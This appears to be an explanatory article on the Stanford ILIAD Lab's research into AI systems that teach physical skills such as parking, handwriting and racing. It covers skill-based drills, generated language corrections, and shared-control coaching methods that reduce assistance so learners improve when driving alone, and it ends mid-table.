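# Stanford ILIAD Lab's research on AI systems that teach and shape human learning

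## What an AI teacher has to do

The ILIAD Lab at Stanford University builds AI systems that teach people physical skills, such as parking, handwriting and racing a car. A teaching system has to leave the learner able to perform the skill with the system switched off. If a learner has to park an oversized van with a transmission she has never used, a self-driving system would park it for her. A shared autonomy system, in which a person and a program control one machine together, would correct her steering as she drove. Both would get the van into the space, but she may be no better at parking it the next day.

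Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) drew much the same contrast in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, and warned that people can come to rely on the usual kinds of help and never do the task alone. They also had practical reasons for wanting a machine to teach. Specialised instructors are expensive and often unavailable, and they may see only what the vehicle does, such as how near the kerb it ends up, and not how hard the learner pressed the brake, which a program can record directly. They did not propose to do without human teachers, who motivate their students and know what a body can safely do.

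### From assistive robots to teaching

The Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) studies how people interact with robots and other AI agents, and its listed aims include robots that "influence humans". Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science and electrical engineering, heads the lab. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, she trains robots to understand people better and looks for ways to give people the skills to work with robots. Sadigh and the computer scientist Dan Boneh co-advise Megha Srivastava, a PhD student and the first author of the main teaching papers.

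The teaching work grew out of research on robots for people with disabilities. In *LILA*, Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) built an interface for the sort of robot arm that might be mounted on a wheelchair. Such an arm can move in seven independent ways, but a joystick has only two axes, so the user normally has to keep switching between modes that control sideways and forward movement, then height and roll, then the remaining angles. With LILA, the user first types an instruction such as "grab the cereal bowl", and a learned model maps the two axes to movements that suit the task. One axis might move the gripper towards the bowl, and the other might tilt the gripper to grasp it.

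Ten university students tried the arm on a mock breakfast table, each doing two tasks with each of three methods. They succeeded more often with LILA than with mode switching or with a robot that acted on the typed instruction alone. These successes were all measured with the help on, which is sensible for somebody who cannot pick up a bowl unaided and will keep using the robot, but wrong for the learner in the van. A year later Srivastava and colleagues made the same point, and cited LILA among the systems that simplify a person's controls without helping her learn to operate the machine.

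Srivastava had also worked on teaching elsewhere. In 2021, Srivastava and Noah Goodman, who later coauthored the 2022 paper, published a method for generating questions for adaptive education. Software that adapted to the student already existed for arithmetic and language courses, but mostly not for physical skills.

### Why success with help says little

In robotics, a policy is the rule, learned or programmed, by which a person or machine picks an action in each situation. The van driver has one, though she could not write it down. She uses the wheel and pedals according to the van's position, direction and speed. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. A reward is a numerical score for how well an attempt went; in the lab's parking simulation, it rises as the car gets closer to the right position in the right bay. An expert demonstration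 is a trajectory from a skilled person or a trained program that serves as the standard for the learner. The parking expert was a program that had learned by trial and error. For a later racing study, a member of a local racing club drove the demonstration laps.

The simplest form of shared autonomy is blended control, a weighted mix of the program's commands and the person's. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, define it in one line, with the program's weight written α:

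command to the vehicle = α × program's command + (1 − α) × learner's command

At α = 0 the learner drives alone, and at α = 1 the program does. The lab's driving studies often set α at 0.8. Suppose the van needs to swing left into the space. The program turns the wheel 30 degrees left, and the learner, who has misjudged the angle, turns it 20 degrees right. The wheels receive a command of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20 degrees left, so the van enters the space even though the learner steered the wrong way.

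She may well conclude from this that turning right was correct. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this risk of a learner crediting a good result to her own wrong input. It therefore scores performance separately with and without the program's help. Assisted performance shows whether practice is safe and the task gets done, while unassisted performance shows whether the learner has learned anything. A system can do very well on one score while the other stays flat or falls. The lab calls it skill atrophy when a person's own ability declines while she relies on assistance.

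The clearest evidence that the two scores can diverge comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was meant to protect learning by offering hints and withholding answers. A third group practised without AI. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades. The researchers then tested all three groups without AI.

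| Group | Grades during practice, against no AI | Later test without AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Both AI groups did better than the students who worked alone during practice, but neither did better on the test. Bastani and colleagues attribute the GPT Base group's lower test scores to students who relied on the chatbot too heavily during practice.

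Students who used GPT Tutor did "spectacularly better" on the practice problems, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, but on the test they only matched students who had practised on their own. The tutor's safeguards removed most or all of the harm, but produced no extra learning that the test could detect. That may be acceptable for a product meant to help with homework, but a system whose whole purpose is to teach has to improve learning more, or at least offer some other benefit, such as safer practice.

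The 17 per cent figure comes from an experiment on written mathematics and does not estimate how shared steering affects a driver. A student who asks a chatbot for an answer knows that she has asked, but a driver under blended control may not notice the correction at all. The same measurement problem applies to both, because a joint result mixes the contributions of the learner and the program. Finding out what the learner can do requires observing her with the program switched off.

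### The teaching problem

Srivastava and colleagues built this requirement into their formal statement of what a teacher is for. They start from the gap between learner and expert. Take a scenario, which for parking means a starting position and a target bay. Record the expert's trajectory in that scenario and the learner's, and let a loss function turn the difference between them into a number. Then add up these numbers over all scenarios, giving more weight to those that come up more often:

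gap(π) = sum over scenarios ξ of P(ξ) × L(expert's trajectory in ξ, learner's trajectory in ξ)

Here π is the learner's policy, P(ξ) is the probability of scenario ξ, and L is the loss. An ideal learner would end with the policy that minimizes the gap. Nobody can record every scenario, so the researchers approximate the sum with the scenarios for which they have expert demonstrations.

The teacher's task is then a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions by someone who cannot see everything that matters. It has a hidden state, observations, actions and a reward.

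The hidden state is the learner's policy. It is hidden because it covers every situation she might meet, and the teacher only ever gets her attempts, which are the observations. Two drivers can leave the van at the same bad angle for quite different reasons: one has never learned to reverse, the other reverses well and brakes too late. The teacher's actions are the practice tasks it sets. After each round of practice the learner's policy moves from π_k to π_(k+1), and the teacher's reward is the amount by which the gap has fallen:

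reward in round k = gap(π_k) − gap(π_(k+1))

Suppose the gap starts at 10 and goes to 7, then 8, then 4. The rewards are 3, −1 and 4, which add up to 6. The total always equals the first gap minus the last, because the values in between cancel. A teacher that maximises its total reward should therefore accept a round in which the learner gets worse if that round prepares a larger improvement. The gap depends on the policy she follows when she acts alone, so a correction that gets the van parked today adds to the reward only if it changes that policy.

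The definition assumes that being more like the expert means being better, which is often true. But Srivastava and colleagues themselves point out that demonstrations from right-handed writers might yield exercises that harm a left-handed student's learning, and that a learner should sometimes depart from the expert's way. A shrinking gap between learner and expert is therefore evidence of skill only when the expert's way suits that learner.

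### The missing model of the learner

A planning algorithm cannot produce a curriculum from this formulation, because nobody has a usable transition function for human motor skills. The transition function maps the learner's current policy π_k and a practice task to the next policy π_(k+1). A planner needs it to choose between ten minutes of reversing and ten minutes of tight forward turns, because it has to predict how each would change the learner's policy.

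Educational software has been more successful with school subjects. Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows from her past answers and predicts how she will do on the next question. It usually treats each question as a separate item and each answer as right or wrong. An attempt at parking, by contrast, is a continuous stream of steering and acceleration that can run to more than a thousand time steps. It is also less repeatable, because a driver starting from the same spot drives differently each time, while a student given the same sum twice in an afternoon will probably give the same answer. Srivastava and colleagues report that adapting knowledge tracing methods to trajectories is quite unstable, and that the methods need data from thousands of students. Their own user studies of parking and handwriting had groups of 20 to 25 people. Other researchers have instead assumed how proficiency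 changes, for example that it drifts over time like a Wiener process, a mathematical model of random motion. This makes planning possible, but the quality of the plan depends on how accurate the assumption is.

Research on programming shows what becomes possible with more data. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to code through projects such as drawing pictures and composing music. The study was a collaboration between Srivastava and researchers at MIT and the University of Florida, rather than one of the lab's motor studies. The records run from 2015 to 2024 and cover 1.3 million usernames, a few of them shared by whole classrooms. Each trace contains the successive versions of a program that a student ran, including mistakes and changes of mind.

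The researchers trained some language models on these full histories and others on the finished programs alone. Both kinds of model learned a numerical profile of each student. The profiles from the full histories better predicted how that student works, such as how often she makes an edit that takes the program further from its final form. So the record of how someone reached a result contains information about the person that isn't in the result itself, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach from trajectories.

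The Pencil Code model predicts how a student will continue editing a program, but it does not supply the missing transition function, even for programming. A teacher needs to know how different lessons affect students, and the study did not give students different lessons and compare the results. Driving and handwriting do not even have an equivalent of Pencil Code.

The lab's methods therefore rely on a judgement about what is worth practising now rather than a prediction of how the learner will change. The 2022 method identifies skills that the expert uses and the learner does not, and builds drills around them. Proximal State Nudging steers the learner towards situations where help currently makes a large difference to her result. Testing whether either judgement is right requires experiments in which people attempt the task alone before and after practising.

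## Choosing what to practise and saying what to change

In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues published a teaching method that breaks a task into skills. A skill is a short stretch of action that recurs across expert demonstrations, such as reversing when parking or drawing a particular curve in handwriting. A single stretch of reversing can vary in far fewer ways than a complete parking manoeuvre, so it is easier to bring a learner close to the expert's performance one skill at a time.

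### Cutting demonstrations into skills

To find the skills, they used an algorithm that Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *CompILE* for artificial agents that learn by imitation. CompILE needs no labels showing what the skills are or where they begin. It trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder reads a demonstration from the start, chooses where to cut it, and represents the segment before the cut with a single code from a fixed list. It then repeats this with the remainder. The decoder is trained to reproduce the expert's actions from the code and the car's position, speed and heading at each moment.

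Because one code has to cover a whole segment, the reconstruction is accurate only if the behaviour within the segment is coherent. During training the cuts are soft, meaning that each time step belongs to each segment with some probability, so the algorithm can move a boundary gradually towards lower error. After training, it makes hard cuts. The user still has to choose the number of segments and their expected length. For parking, Srivastava and colleagues allowed 16 codes and expected about four segments per demonstration. They also discarded skills too short for a person to perceive, and preferred the settings that gave the most varied set of skills.

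CompILE sometimes cuts in the wrong place. Kipf and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that touched three coloured targets in turn, so they knew where each movement ended. It recovered the exact boundaries 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for a simpler method that cuts wherever the next action is hard to predict. With five targets, its accuracy fell to 42 per cent. The codes can also stand for something unexpected. In a grid world where the agent had to visit or pick up particular kinds of object, they mostly corresponded to locations. A skill found this way may therefore not be one a driving instructor would recognise.

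Human experts can be inconsistent when they divide a task into skills. Srivastava and colleagues asked three experts at the parking task to mark the skill boundaries in ten successful attempts, with no time limit. The ten contained only three different demonstrations, so the experts saw repeats. Two of them divided identical demonstrations quite differently on different occasions, sometimes into a different number of skills. The third was more consistent, and CompILE's boundaries were close to that person's.

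This is a fair argument against relying on people just because they park well, though an experienced instructor might have done better than these three. Consistency alone does not make a skill worth practising. CompILE always cuts the same sequence in the same way, but so would a program that divided every demonstration into equal lengths.

### From test to drill

Once the teacher has a list of skills, it has to find out which ones the learner lacks. Suppose the skills are A, B and C, and the expert's demonstrations use them in the order ABC in one scenario, CA in a second and BC in a third.

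The teacher first chooses scenarios for a test. At each step it adds the scenario whose demonstration contains the most skills not yet covered, until it has enough scenarios. It picks ABC first because ABC covers all three skills. Neither CA nor BC then adds a new skill, so it can pick either; say it picks CA.

The learner now attempts both, and CompILE cuts up her attempts just as it did the expert's. Only skill A turns up in each. Her rewards are −6 for the first attempt and −4 for the second, on a scale where zero is perfect. Every skill starts with a score of zero. Wherever the expert used a skill and she did not, the teacher adds her reward for that attempt, divided by the skill's position in the expert's sequence:

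score of a skill = sum, over the tests where it is missing, of (learner's reward ÷ position in the expert's sequence)

| Skill | Test on ABC (reward −6) | Test on CA (reward −4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | present, 0 | present, 0 | 0 |
| B | −6 ÷ 2 = −3 | not needed | −3 |
| C | −6 ÷ 3 = −2 | −4 ÷ 1 = −4 | −6 |

(Positions count from one, as in the paper's equation. The printed pseudocode starts at zero, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the first skill was missing.)

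Dividing by position gives early failures more weight. Later skills are often useless without the earlier ones, and a learner who goes wrong at the start may never get to show whether she can do the rest.

C has the lowest score, so the teacher builds a drill around C. A drill is a practice sequence that joins skills which often occur together. BC occurs twice in the expert's demonstrations and CA only once, so the teacher picks BC, repeats it three times to get BCBCBC, and replaces each letter with a recorded stretch of the expert's actions. The learner can then watch and imitate the drill, practising C and the transition between B and C. The study's writing drills also repeated a pair three times, while its parking drills went through three skills once.

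The scoring is rather crude. It treats a skill as present or missing, so a learner who reverses badly but recognisably loses no points for reversing. The reward also applies to the whole attempt, so in the test on ABC the same −6 counts against both B and C, even if B caused all the trouble and the learner would have managed C well from a better position. Dividing by position reduces this problem but does not remove it.

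### Does the practice work?

Srivastava and colleagues first tried the full procedure on two simulated learners, neural networks trained to park by copying the expert program. They stopped training one after 50 passes through the data instead of 400. The other had all 400, but reversing appeared in only 20 per cent of its data, which should have left it weak at reversing. The teacher tested each network and identified its three weakest skills. The researchers then compared further training on drills for those skills, on random drills and on whole demonstrations, using the same amount of data each time.

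The undertrained network gained more from drills, whether random or individualised, than from whole demonstrations. Individualising the drills made no significant difference, which makes sense because a network that is mediocre at everything has no special need for one drill over another. The network that was weak at reversing did significantly better with individualised drills than with anything else, and random drills left it slightly worse off than whole demonstrations did. This suggests that CompILE had picked out something like reversing as a skill. But these networks learn by adjusting their weights to match recorded actions, so they are a poor guide to how a person learns from twenty minutes with a joystick.

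The human learners were crowdworkers who either parked a simulated car with an on-screen joystick or traced sequences of Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad. Each did two scenarios as a pre-test, practised, then did five more, and the researchers measured how much the average reward rose. The first experiment compared three ways of practising for about the same length of time, with 20 people per group for parking and 25 for writing. One group practised the three most common skills separately, another practised full attempts, and the third practised slices of the expert's demonstration, cut at equal intervals regardless of what was happening in them.

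In both tasks, people who practised skills improved significantly more than people who practised full attempts (p < .05). People who practised equal time slices did significantly worse than the skills group in parking, but not in writing. The researchers suggest that characters and curves make sense on their own wherever the cuts fall, while a driver gains more from practising stretches in which the actions are alike. If so, using CompILE to find skills is worth the extra work mainly in tasks like parking, and the study gives little reason to prefer it to equal time slices for handwriting.

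Some of the participants who had practised separate skills asked afterwards for "a string of 2 characters" or for more repetition, which is roughly what a drill provides. But when Srivastava and colleagues tested drills, random ones did no better than separate skills. Individualised drills did only marginally better, with p-values of about .09 and .06 in the two tasks. A p-value of .09 means that if the drills made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about nine times in a hundred. The conventional threshold is fewer than five.

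The paper's abstract reports that practising skills brings a benefit of "around 40%" over full attempts, and that individualised drills can bring "up to 25% further improvement". The first figure is better supported, with significant differences in both tasks, at least for a test taken straight after practice. The 25 per cent is the most favourable result, as "up to" indicates, and rests on the marginal comparison, though the difference was in the same direction in both tasks. Random drills also joined skills together but did not help, so if the extra gain is real, it probably comes from choosing the right skill to work on.

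Even then, working on the weakest skill may not be the best use of the learner's time. *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule of always practising the weakest skill with planning the practice, on a much narrower task. Thirty-six people wore a device that recorded 20 finger joint angles, and learned to move a cursor to one of four targets by bending their fingers. The researchers knew exactly how finger movements translated into cursor movements, so they could build a mathematical model of how a person learns that relation, which nobody has for parking.

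Twelve people practised random targets, twelve practised whichever movement they were doing worst, and twelve practised targets that the program chose by simulating the learner four trials ahead. The researchers estimate that the planned-target group reached 80 per cent of full learning 80 trials sooner than the worst-movement group and 109 trials sooner than the random group. This estimate may overstate the planner's advantage because it comes from the same model that chose the targets, but the planned-target group also moved the cursor in straighter lines.

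### Putting a correction into words

A learner can practise a drill without finding out what she did wrong. In *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023) built CORGI, a model that takes the learner's trajectory and an expert's and generates a short correction such as "brake sooner". Because nobody can predict which correction would help a learner most, the researchers trained CORGI to imitate the corrections people would write.

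The researchers collected 2,023 corrections from crowdworkers, who compared pairs of trajectories in three kinds of task: drawing characters, steering a simulated vehicle into a parking space, and whole-body movements such as jumping and throwing. A larger language model then paraphrased each correction three times. For example, it rephrased one worker's "turner slightly later" as "Delay your turn a bit".

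The wording comes from GPT-2, a small and very old language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of 768 numbers. CORGI's trajectory encoder, a three-layer neural network, turns a trajectory into 20 lists of the same length, which can be used in a prompt as if they were words. The prompt consists of the word "student", the learner's 20 lists, the word "expert", the expert's 20 lists and the word "correction", and GPT-2 continues from there. The researchers trained the encoder until GPT-2 gave a high probability to the corrections that people had written. They left GPT-2 unchanged, hoping to keep its broader command of language for cases that the small dataset did not cover.

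The researchers tested CORGI on two alphabets, a bike with its own handling, and the movements of waving and doing jumping jacks, all of which they had held out of training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correction a person actually wrote. They then replaced that correction with a random one from the same task, or the learner's trajectory with another learner's. If CORGI had learned only how people talk about parking, for example, these swaps would make no difference to perplexity.

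| Unfamiliar domain | Perplexity, correct match | Correction swapped | Learner swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 246 | 249 | 256 |
| Steering | 194 | 194 | 218 |
| Movement | 109 | 123 | 111 |

The differences are small. For the bike, the correct correction was no more probable than a random one, whereas for the vehicles CORGI had trained on, the three figures were 51, 84 and 96. The corrections CORGI wrote itself look better. In the unfamiliar domains, they resembled people's corrections more than randomly chosen human ones did, with similarity scores of 0.34 against 0.21 for drawing, 0.31 against 0.22 for steering and 0.24 against 0.18 for movement. The similarity score is unreliable, though, since it gave zero to "you nailed it!" where a person had written "well done, perfect!" On balance, CORGI adapts its advice to the individual learner in tasks it was trained on, but there is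 only weak evidence that it does so in other tasks.

To test learning, another 60 crowdworkers each had three tries at drawing a character to match an expert trajectory that they could not see. After each try they got a score from 0 to 100. Twenty also got a correction from CORGI, 20 got a random correction and 20 got none. Between the first try and the third, scores rose by an average of 1.84 points in the CORGI group, but fell by 0.17 in the random group and 0.20 in the group without corrections. The effect size was medium (Cohen's d = 0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.1), and the gain was small on a 100-point scale. About 70 per cent of the corrections concerned size, so some of the improvement may have come simply from people learning how large to draw.

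Srivastava and colleagues also gave 20 people a visual overlay on the canvas instead of words. This group scored about 10 points higher overall than the CORGI group but improved by only 0.39 points from first try to last. The researchers think learners can remember verbal advice for longer, but they did not test this. The overlay group may also have improved little because people who start with a high score have less room to improve.

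CORGI comments on an attempt as a whole, and its developers suggested that a later system might first divide the attempt into skills and then correct each one. CORGI also needs an expert trajectory every time it gives feedback. *AIDE* (Ito, 2026) removed that requirement for basketball and soccer. The system compares learners with experts while it is being trained, and afterwards works from the learner's body positions alone. On basketball, its comments were about as good as those of systems that still needed an expert reference, though Ito assessed the text and not whether players improved.

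An AI agent can also supply the advice from its own experience. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare an agent's best and worst attempts at a task and write a rule that explained the difference. The rule then guided the agent's further learning. When 50 university students tried to solve an unfamiliar maze, those given a rule of this kind, such as "go south from red cells", needed fewer steps than those who saw the best route through a similar maze or got no help. The students with a rule could see it throughout, so the study did not test how well they would do once it was taken away.

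At the Toyota Research Institute, Costa, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *From Dashboards to Dialogue*, gave 16 people in a driving simulator spoken or written coaching from a language model after each lap. They found short-term gains in lap time, average speed and steering control compared with reviewing video and data alone, along with slightly more nervousness.

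## Helping during practice without taking over

A learner gets drills and spoken corrections between attempts. A program that shares the controls can teach her while she is driving and stop her from crashing, but it can also hide her mistakes. Z-COACH, from the 2025 paper on proximal teaching, and Proximal State Nudging, from May 2026, are two of the lab's methods that try to avoid hiding her mistakes. Both compare how she does with and without help to decide what she should work on, then let her do more of that part herself.

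### The zone of proximal development

The comparison goes back to Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934. He objected to tests that measure only what a child can do alone, because two children with the same score may differ greatly in what they can do with a teacher's help. The zone of proximal development is his term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a subtraction. The learner drives some laps alone and some under blended control, and Z-COACH scores each skill both ways. Suppose she gets these scores out of 100:

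| Skill | Alone | With help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Throttle | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Steering | 70 | 80 | 10 |

Z-COACH would have this student practise throttle, where help makes the most difference, even though braking is her worst skill. Her braking stays poor even with help, which suggests that she has to learn something else first. That is plausible on a racetrack, since a driver who never reaches high speed gets little chance to practise braking.

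The subtraction is cruder than Vygotsky's idea, though. A child given a hint still has to solve the problem, but at α = 0.8 the program does most of the steering. A large difference may mean only that the program drives well where the learner drives badly. If help raised every skill to the same score, say 80, the learner's worst skill would always show the largest difference, and Z-COACH would make the same choice as the simpler rule. The assisted laps add information only if the learner's scores with help differ between skills.

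A 12-week chess course suggests that a teacher should hold back some of its help once it has found the zone. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes the course, which Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and a colleague ran for more than 200 students. All of them got automatic tips at key moments, and some could also ask an AI for help at any time. Those with the extra help improved by 30 per cent, against 64 per cent for the others, but they also played 24 per cent fewer training games. The loss came from requests for help on problems that were hard but within the student's reach. Help with trivial or very difficult problems made little difference. This finding about difficulty is less secure than the comparison between the groups, because the students chose when to ask.

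### Coaching one control at a time

Z-COACH needs skills that a driver can recognise. CompILE, the algorithm that cuts demonstrations into skills, labels them only with numbered codes, so a driver would not know what to practise. The researchers therefore used a professional coach's remarks to one driver in a simulator, such as "off the gas here", each tied to a place on the track. A language model, Llama 3, sorted the remarks into eight groups. Most were recognisable parts of driving, such as braking, throttle control and lane positioning, but one was encouragement ("there you go").

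The researchers then retrained CompILE so that the code for each stretch of track had to predict both the expert's actions and the group that the nearest remark belonged to. It reproduced the actions as accurately as before, and its segments now made more sense to people. For example, it grouped together the stretches where a driver needs full throttle and no steering, and did the same with the entries to sharp turns.

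CompILE also gives the probability that a stretch belongs to each skill, which Z-COACH uses as a weight:

learnability of skill z = sum over stretches i of p(z, i) × (score with help on i − score alone on i)

The learner's score is how closely their lap matches an expert's, after dynamic time warping aligns the two laps to allow for their different speeds. If a stretch is 90 per cent likely to be about throttle and 10 per cent steering, a 10-point improvement there adds 9 points to throttle and 1 to steering.

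Once Z-COACH has chosen steering, brake or throttle, the learner gets full control of it. The program sets α to 0 for that control and 0.8 for the other two. A learner working on the throttle decides alone how hard to accelerate, while the program does most of the steering and braking. She can feel how the throttle affects the car without having to get everything else right at the same time.

### Does Z-COACH choose well?

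Fifty people, mostly university students, drove in a simulation of Thunderhill, a Californian racetrack. None had driven on a racetrack before. The researchers used the first 20 to test the choice of skill. Half of these drivers had strong help on their assisted laps (α = 0.8) and half had very weak help (α = 0.05). A professional racing coach watched videos of all 20 and ranked the three controls in the order he would teach them.

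With strong help, Z-COACH agreed with the coach more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the assisted score with a constant, so that the method was based only on how badly the learner drives alone. This version was significantly less accurate, which shows that the assisted laps added information, though they added less when the help was weak.

This is good evidence that the subtraction does more than find the worst skill, but the 90 per cent figure comes from only ten drivers and one coach, and another coach might have ranked the controls differently. The coach also thought that only two of the 20 drivers should start with braking. For the other 18, the choice was between steering and throttle, and guessing at random between those two would have been right about half the time. Even perfect agreement would show only that the method can imitate this coach, not that his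 order is the best one for learning.

The other 30 drivers took part in the coaching comparison. They drove two laps alone, two with strong help and one more alone, then practised for five minutes. One group practised without help and the other with Z-COACH. Everybody then drove three laps alone.

| Average change, first laps to last | Self-practice | Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 s | −29 s |
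| Jerk | +2.1 | −6.6 |
| Lane invasions | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Laps completed within three minutes | +7 percentage points | +28 percentage points |

(Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower is smoother. Lane invasions count how often the car crossed a lane line or left the track.)

The differences in lap time, jerk and lane invasions were statistically significant, and the drivers had no help on the laps where these were measured. The coached drivers seem to have learned something in five minutes that those who practiced alone did not. The lap times include only completed laps, so they depend partly on which drivers finished.

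The study cannot show that choosing the right skill caused the improvement. The coached drivers practised the skill with the highest learnability, but a program also handled the other controls for them, and they were told what to concentrate on. No group received the same coaching on a randomly chosen control. In the lab's 2022 study, individualised drills were only marginally better than random ones. A random choice might have done nearly as well here too, particularly if most beginners benefit from concentrating on one control at a time.

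### Steering the learner towards useful situations

Z-COACH picks one skill for a whole practice session. Srivastava and colleagues designed Proximal State Nudging to pick situations instead, from moment to moment, where a situation is the car's position, direction and speed. A driver who can already take a turn well from the ideal line may not know how to recover when she drifts wide. She would learn more from being a little wide, as long as she does not crash.

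The estimate of learnability is again a subtraction:

learnability of situation s = expected reward from s with help − expected reward from s alone

To estimate learnability, the researchers collect attempts with and without help and fit a model to each set. Each model predicts the reward from any situation. Learnability is the difference between the two predictions, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It should be low where the learner needs no help and where she fails even with help.

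While she drives, the program generates several short paths that the car could follow from where it is now. It uses beam search, which extends a few candidate paths step by step and drops the less promising ones. Each path gets a score:

J = w1 × average learnability along the path + w2 × reward

The lab set both weights to 0.5. Suppose one path takes the car slightly wide into a turn and has a learnability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.4, while another stays on the ideal line and has a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9. The wide path scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and the ideal line scores 0.55, so the program nudges the driver wide. It carries out only the first action of that path, then searches again.

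The algorithm also reduces help where learnability is high:

new α = α × (1 − learnability)

With α = 0.8 and a learnability of 0.75, the new α is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. In the earlier van example, the learner steers 20 degrees right while the program steers 30 degrees left. At α = 0.8 the program's steering hid her mistake, but at α = 0.2 the command is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10, or 10 degrees right, so she can see the van go the wrong way.

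This fits the chess result, since the program holds back help where the learner could gain the most from trying. It is also risky, because high learnability means that she does much worse without help. Her only protections are whatever help remains and the reward term, which is supposed to keep her away from paths likely to end badly.

### Simulated learners, then people

The lab first tried Proximal State Nudging in LunarLander, a simple computer game about landing a spacecraft, with neural networks as students. One rival method came from *Fake It Till You Make It* (Bragg and Brunskill, 2020), which introduced the term "learning-compatible" for help that also promotes learning. That method overrides the student only when the expert's action is much better, and then only some of the time. Students trained with Proximal State Nudging landed better on their own than students trained with any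 rival method or with no help. They also crashed much less during training than students with no help.

The version that people used was simpler. In the game, the program updated its estimate every 30 attempts as the student improved. For people, the researchers fitted the estimate to other novices beforehand and kept it fixed, assuming that learnability would not change much within an hour. The estimate could therefore vary with a driver's position and speed, but not with what that driver had learned.

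For racing, the researchers used linear regression so that the program could respond without delay. With other inputs equal, a linear model's output can only rise or fall steadily as speed increases. It therefore cannot rate a moderate speed as more useful than both a slow and a fast one, which is the pattern one would expect from Vygotsky's idea. The researchers could have avoided this limit by transforming the inputs, but they do not mention doing so.

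Thirty students took part in the racing study, ten in each of three groups. They drove two laps alone, practised for two laps, and drove two more alone. The group with Proximal State Nudging improved its lap time by about five times as much as the group with ordinary blended control, a significant difference. It also moved significantly closer to the expert's driving, and drove more smoothly, than the group that practised alone. But the group that practised alone improved its lap time significantly more, and all the students had been told to finish the lap as quickly as possible. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers concentrated on speed and neglected the rest of their driving. They also collided more than twice as often during practice as either group with help, which on a real track could easily matter more than a few seconds of lap time.

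Another 30 students, again ten per group, had to parallel park in a 13-metre gap between two cars. The program chose among eight starting places for the manoeuvre and guided the learner to the one with the highest learnability. The researchers set the reward term to a constant, which added the same amount to every option and so could not affect the choice. The estimates were also fixed, so the program would send every learner to the same place whenever it had the same eight to choose from, which may be good teaching but could also be done by marking that place on the road.

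The students were tested alone, first from the angle they had started at before practice and then from an unfamiliar one. The group with Proximal State Nudging improved more than both others, but the strong effects came mainly from the unfamiliar angle, as did the paper's headline figure of "up to 7x" larger gains than blended control. Doing well from a new angle is arguably better evidence of skill than repeating a familiar manoeuvre. But the ratio of two improvements is a poor measure of how much more one group improved, because it becomes very large whenever the smaller improvement is close to zero.

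The racing result supports the paper's other headline figure of 50 per cent fewer collisions than self-practice. In parking, learners with Proximal State Nudging had just over 40 per cent fewer collisions than those practising alone, but blended control was safer still. The method therefore involved a trade-off in both tasks, giving up some speed compared with self-practice in racing and some safety compared with blended control in parking.

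It is also hard to tell which part of the method helped, because no experiment tested nudging learners towards useful situations separately from reducing help there. For parking, the paper gives a fixed α of 0.8 and does not mention reducing help.

### Slower learning and skill atrophy

The paper's title refers to reducing skill atrophy, but its human studies are about beginners. If a beginner improves less with blended control than she would have alone, she has missed a chance to learn rather than lost a skill she already had.

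De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) call experimental evidence of skill loss from automation "scarce" in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, a review of the arguments about automated driving. A proper test would have to follow people with and without the automation for a long time, and few drivers would agree to that. They describe a 1958 laboratory experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane level and came back one to two years later. For the first 15 minutes, the participants did worse than at the end of their original practice. Other research the review cites suggests that people generally retain continuous skills like this one well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. Steering is a continuous skill, so a driver who relies on assistance may lose it more slowly than the term "atrophy" implies. The lab's studies cannot show whether this is true, because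 they tested everybody within about an hour.

### A simpler way to hold back

A teacher can also reduce its help as the learner improves, without estimating learnability. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this at the University of Michigan in *Cyber Racing Coach*. Their coauthors included researchers from the Toyota Research Institute, which also worked with the Stanford lab on both of its racing studies. They used haptic shared control, in which a motor turns the steering wheel so that the driver can feel the program's corrections in her hands, which blended control does not allow. The program handled the speed throughout, so she only had to steer.

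Help starts at 100, where the motor cancels out whatever the driver does. After each lap she gets a score out of 100, with a pass mark of 90. A score of 70 would raise the level of help by 0.8 × (90 − 70) = 16 points, and a score of 96 would lower it by 1.5 × (96 − 90) = 9 points. The program then averages the result with a preset curve and keeps it between an upper and a lower limit, both of which fall over the course of training. The driver's performance affects how fast the help fades, but it reaches zero by the end even if she drives badly.

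Forty-eight people drove eight laps alone, trained for 25 laps, took a ten-minute break and drove eight more laps alone.

| Training | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
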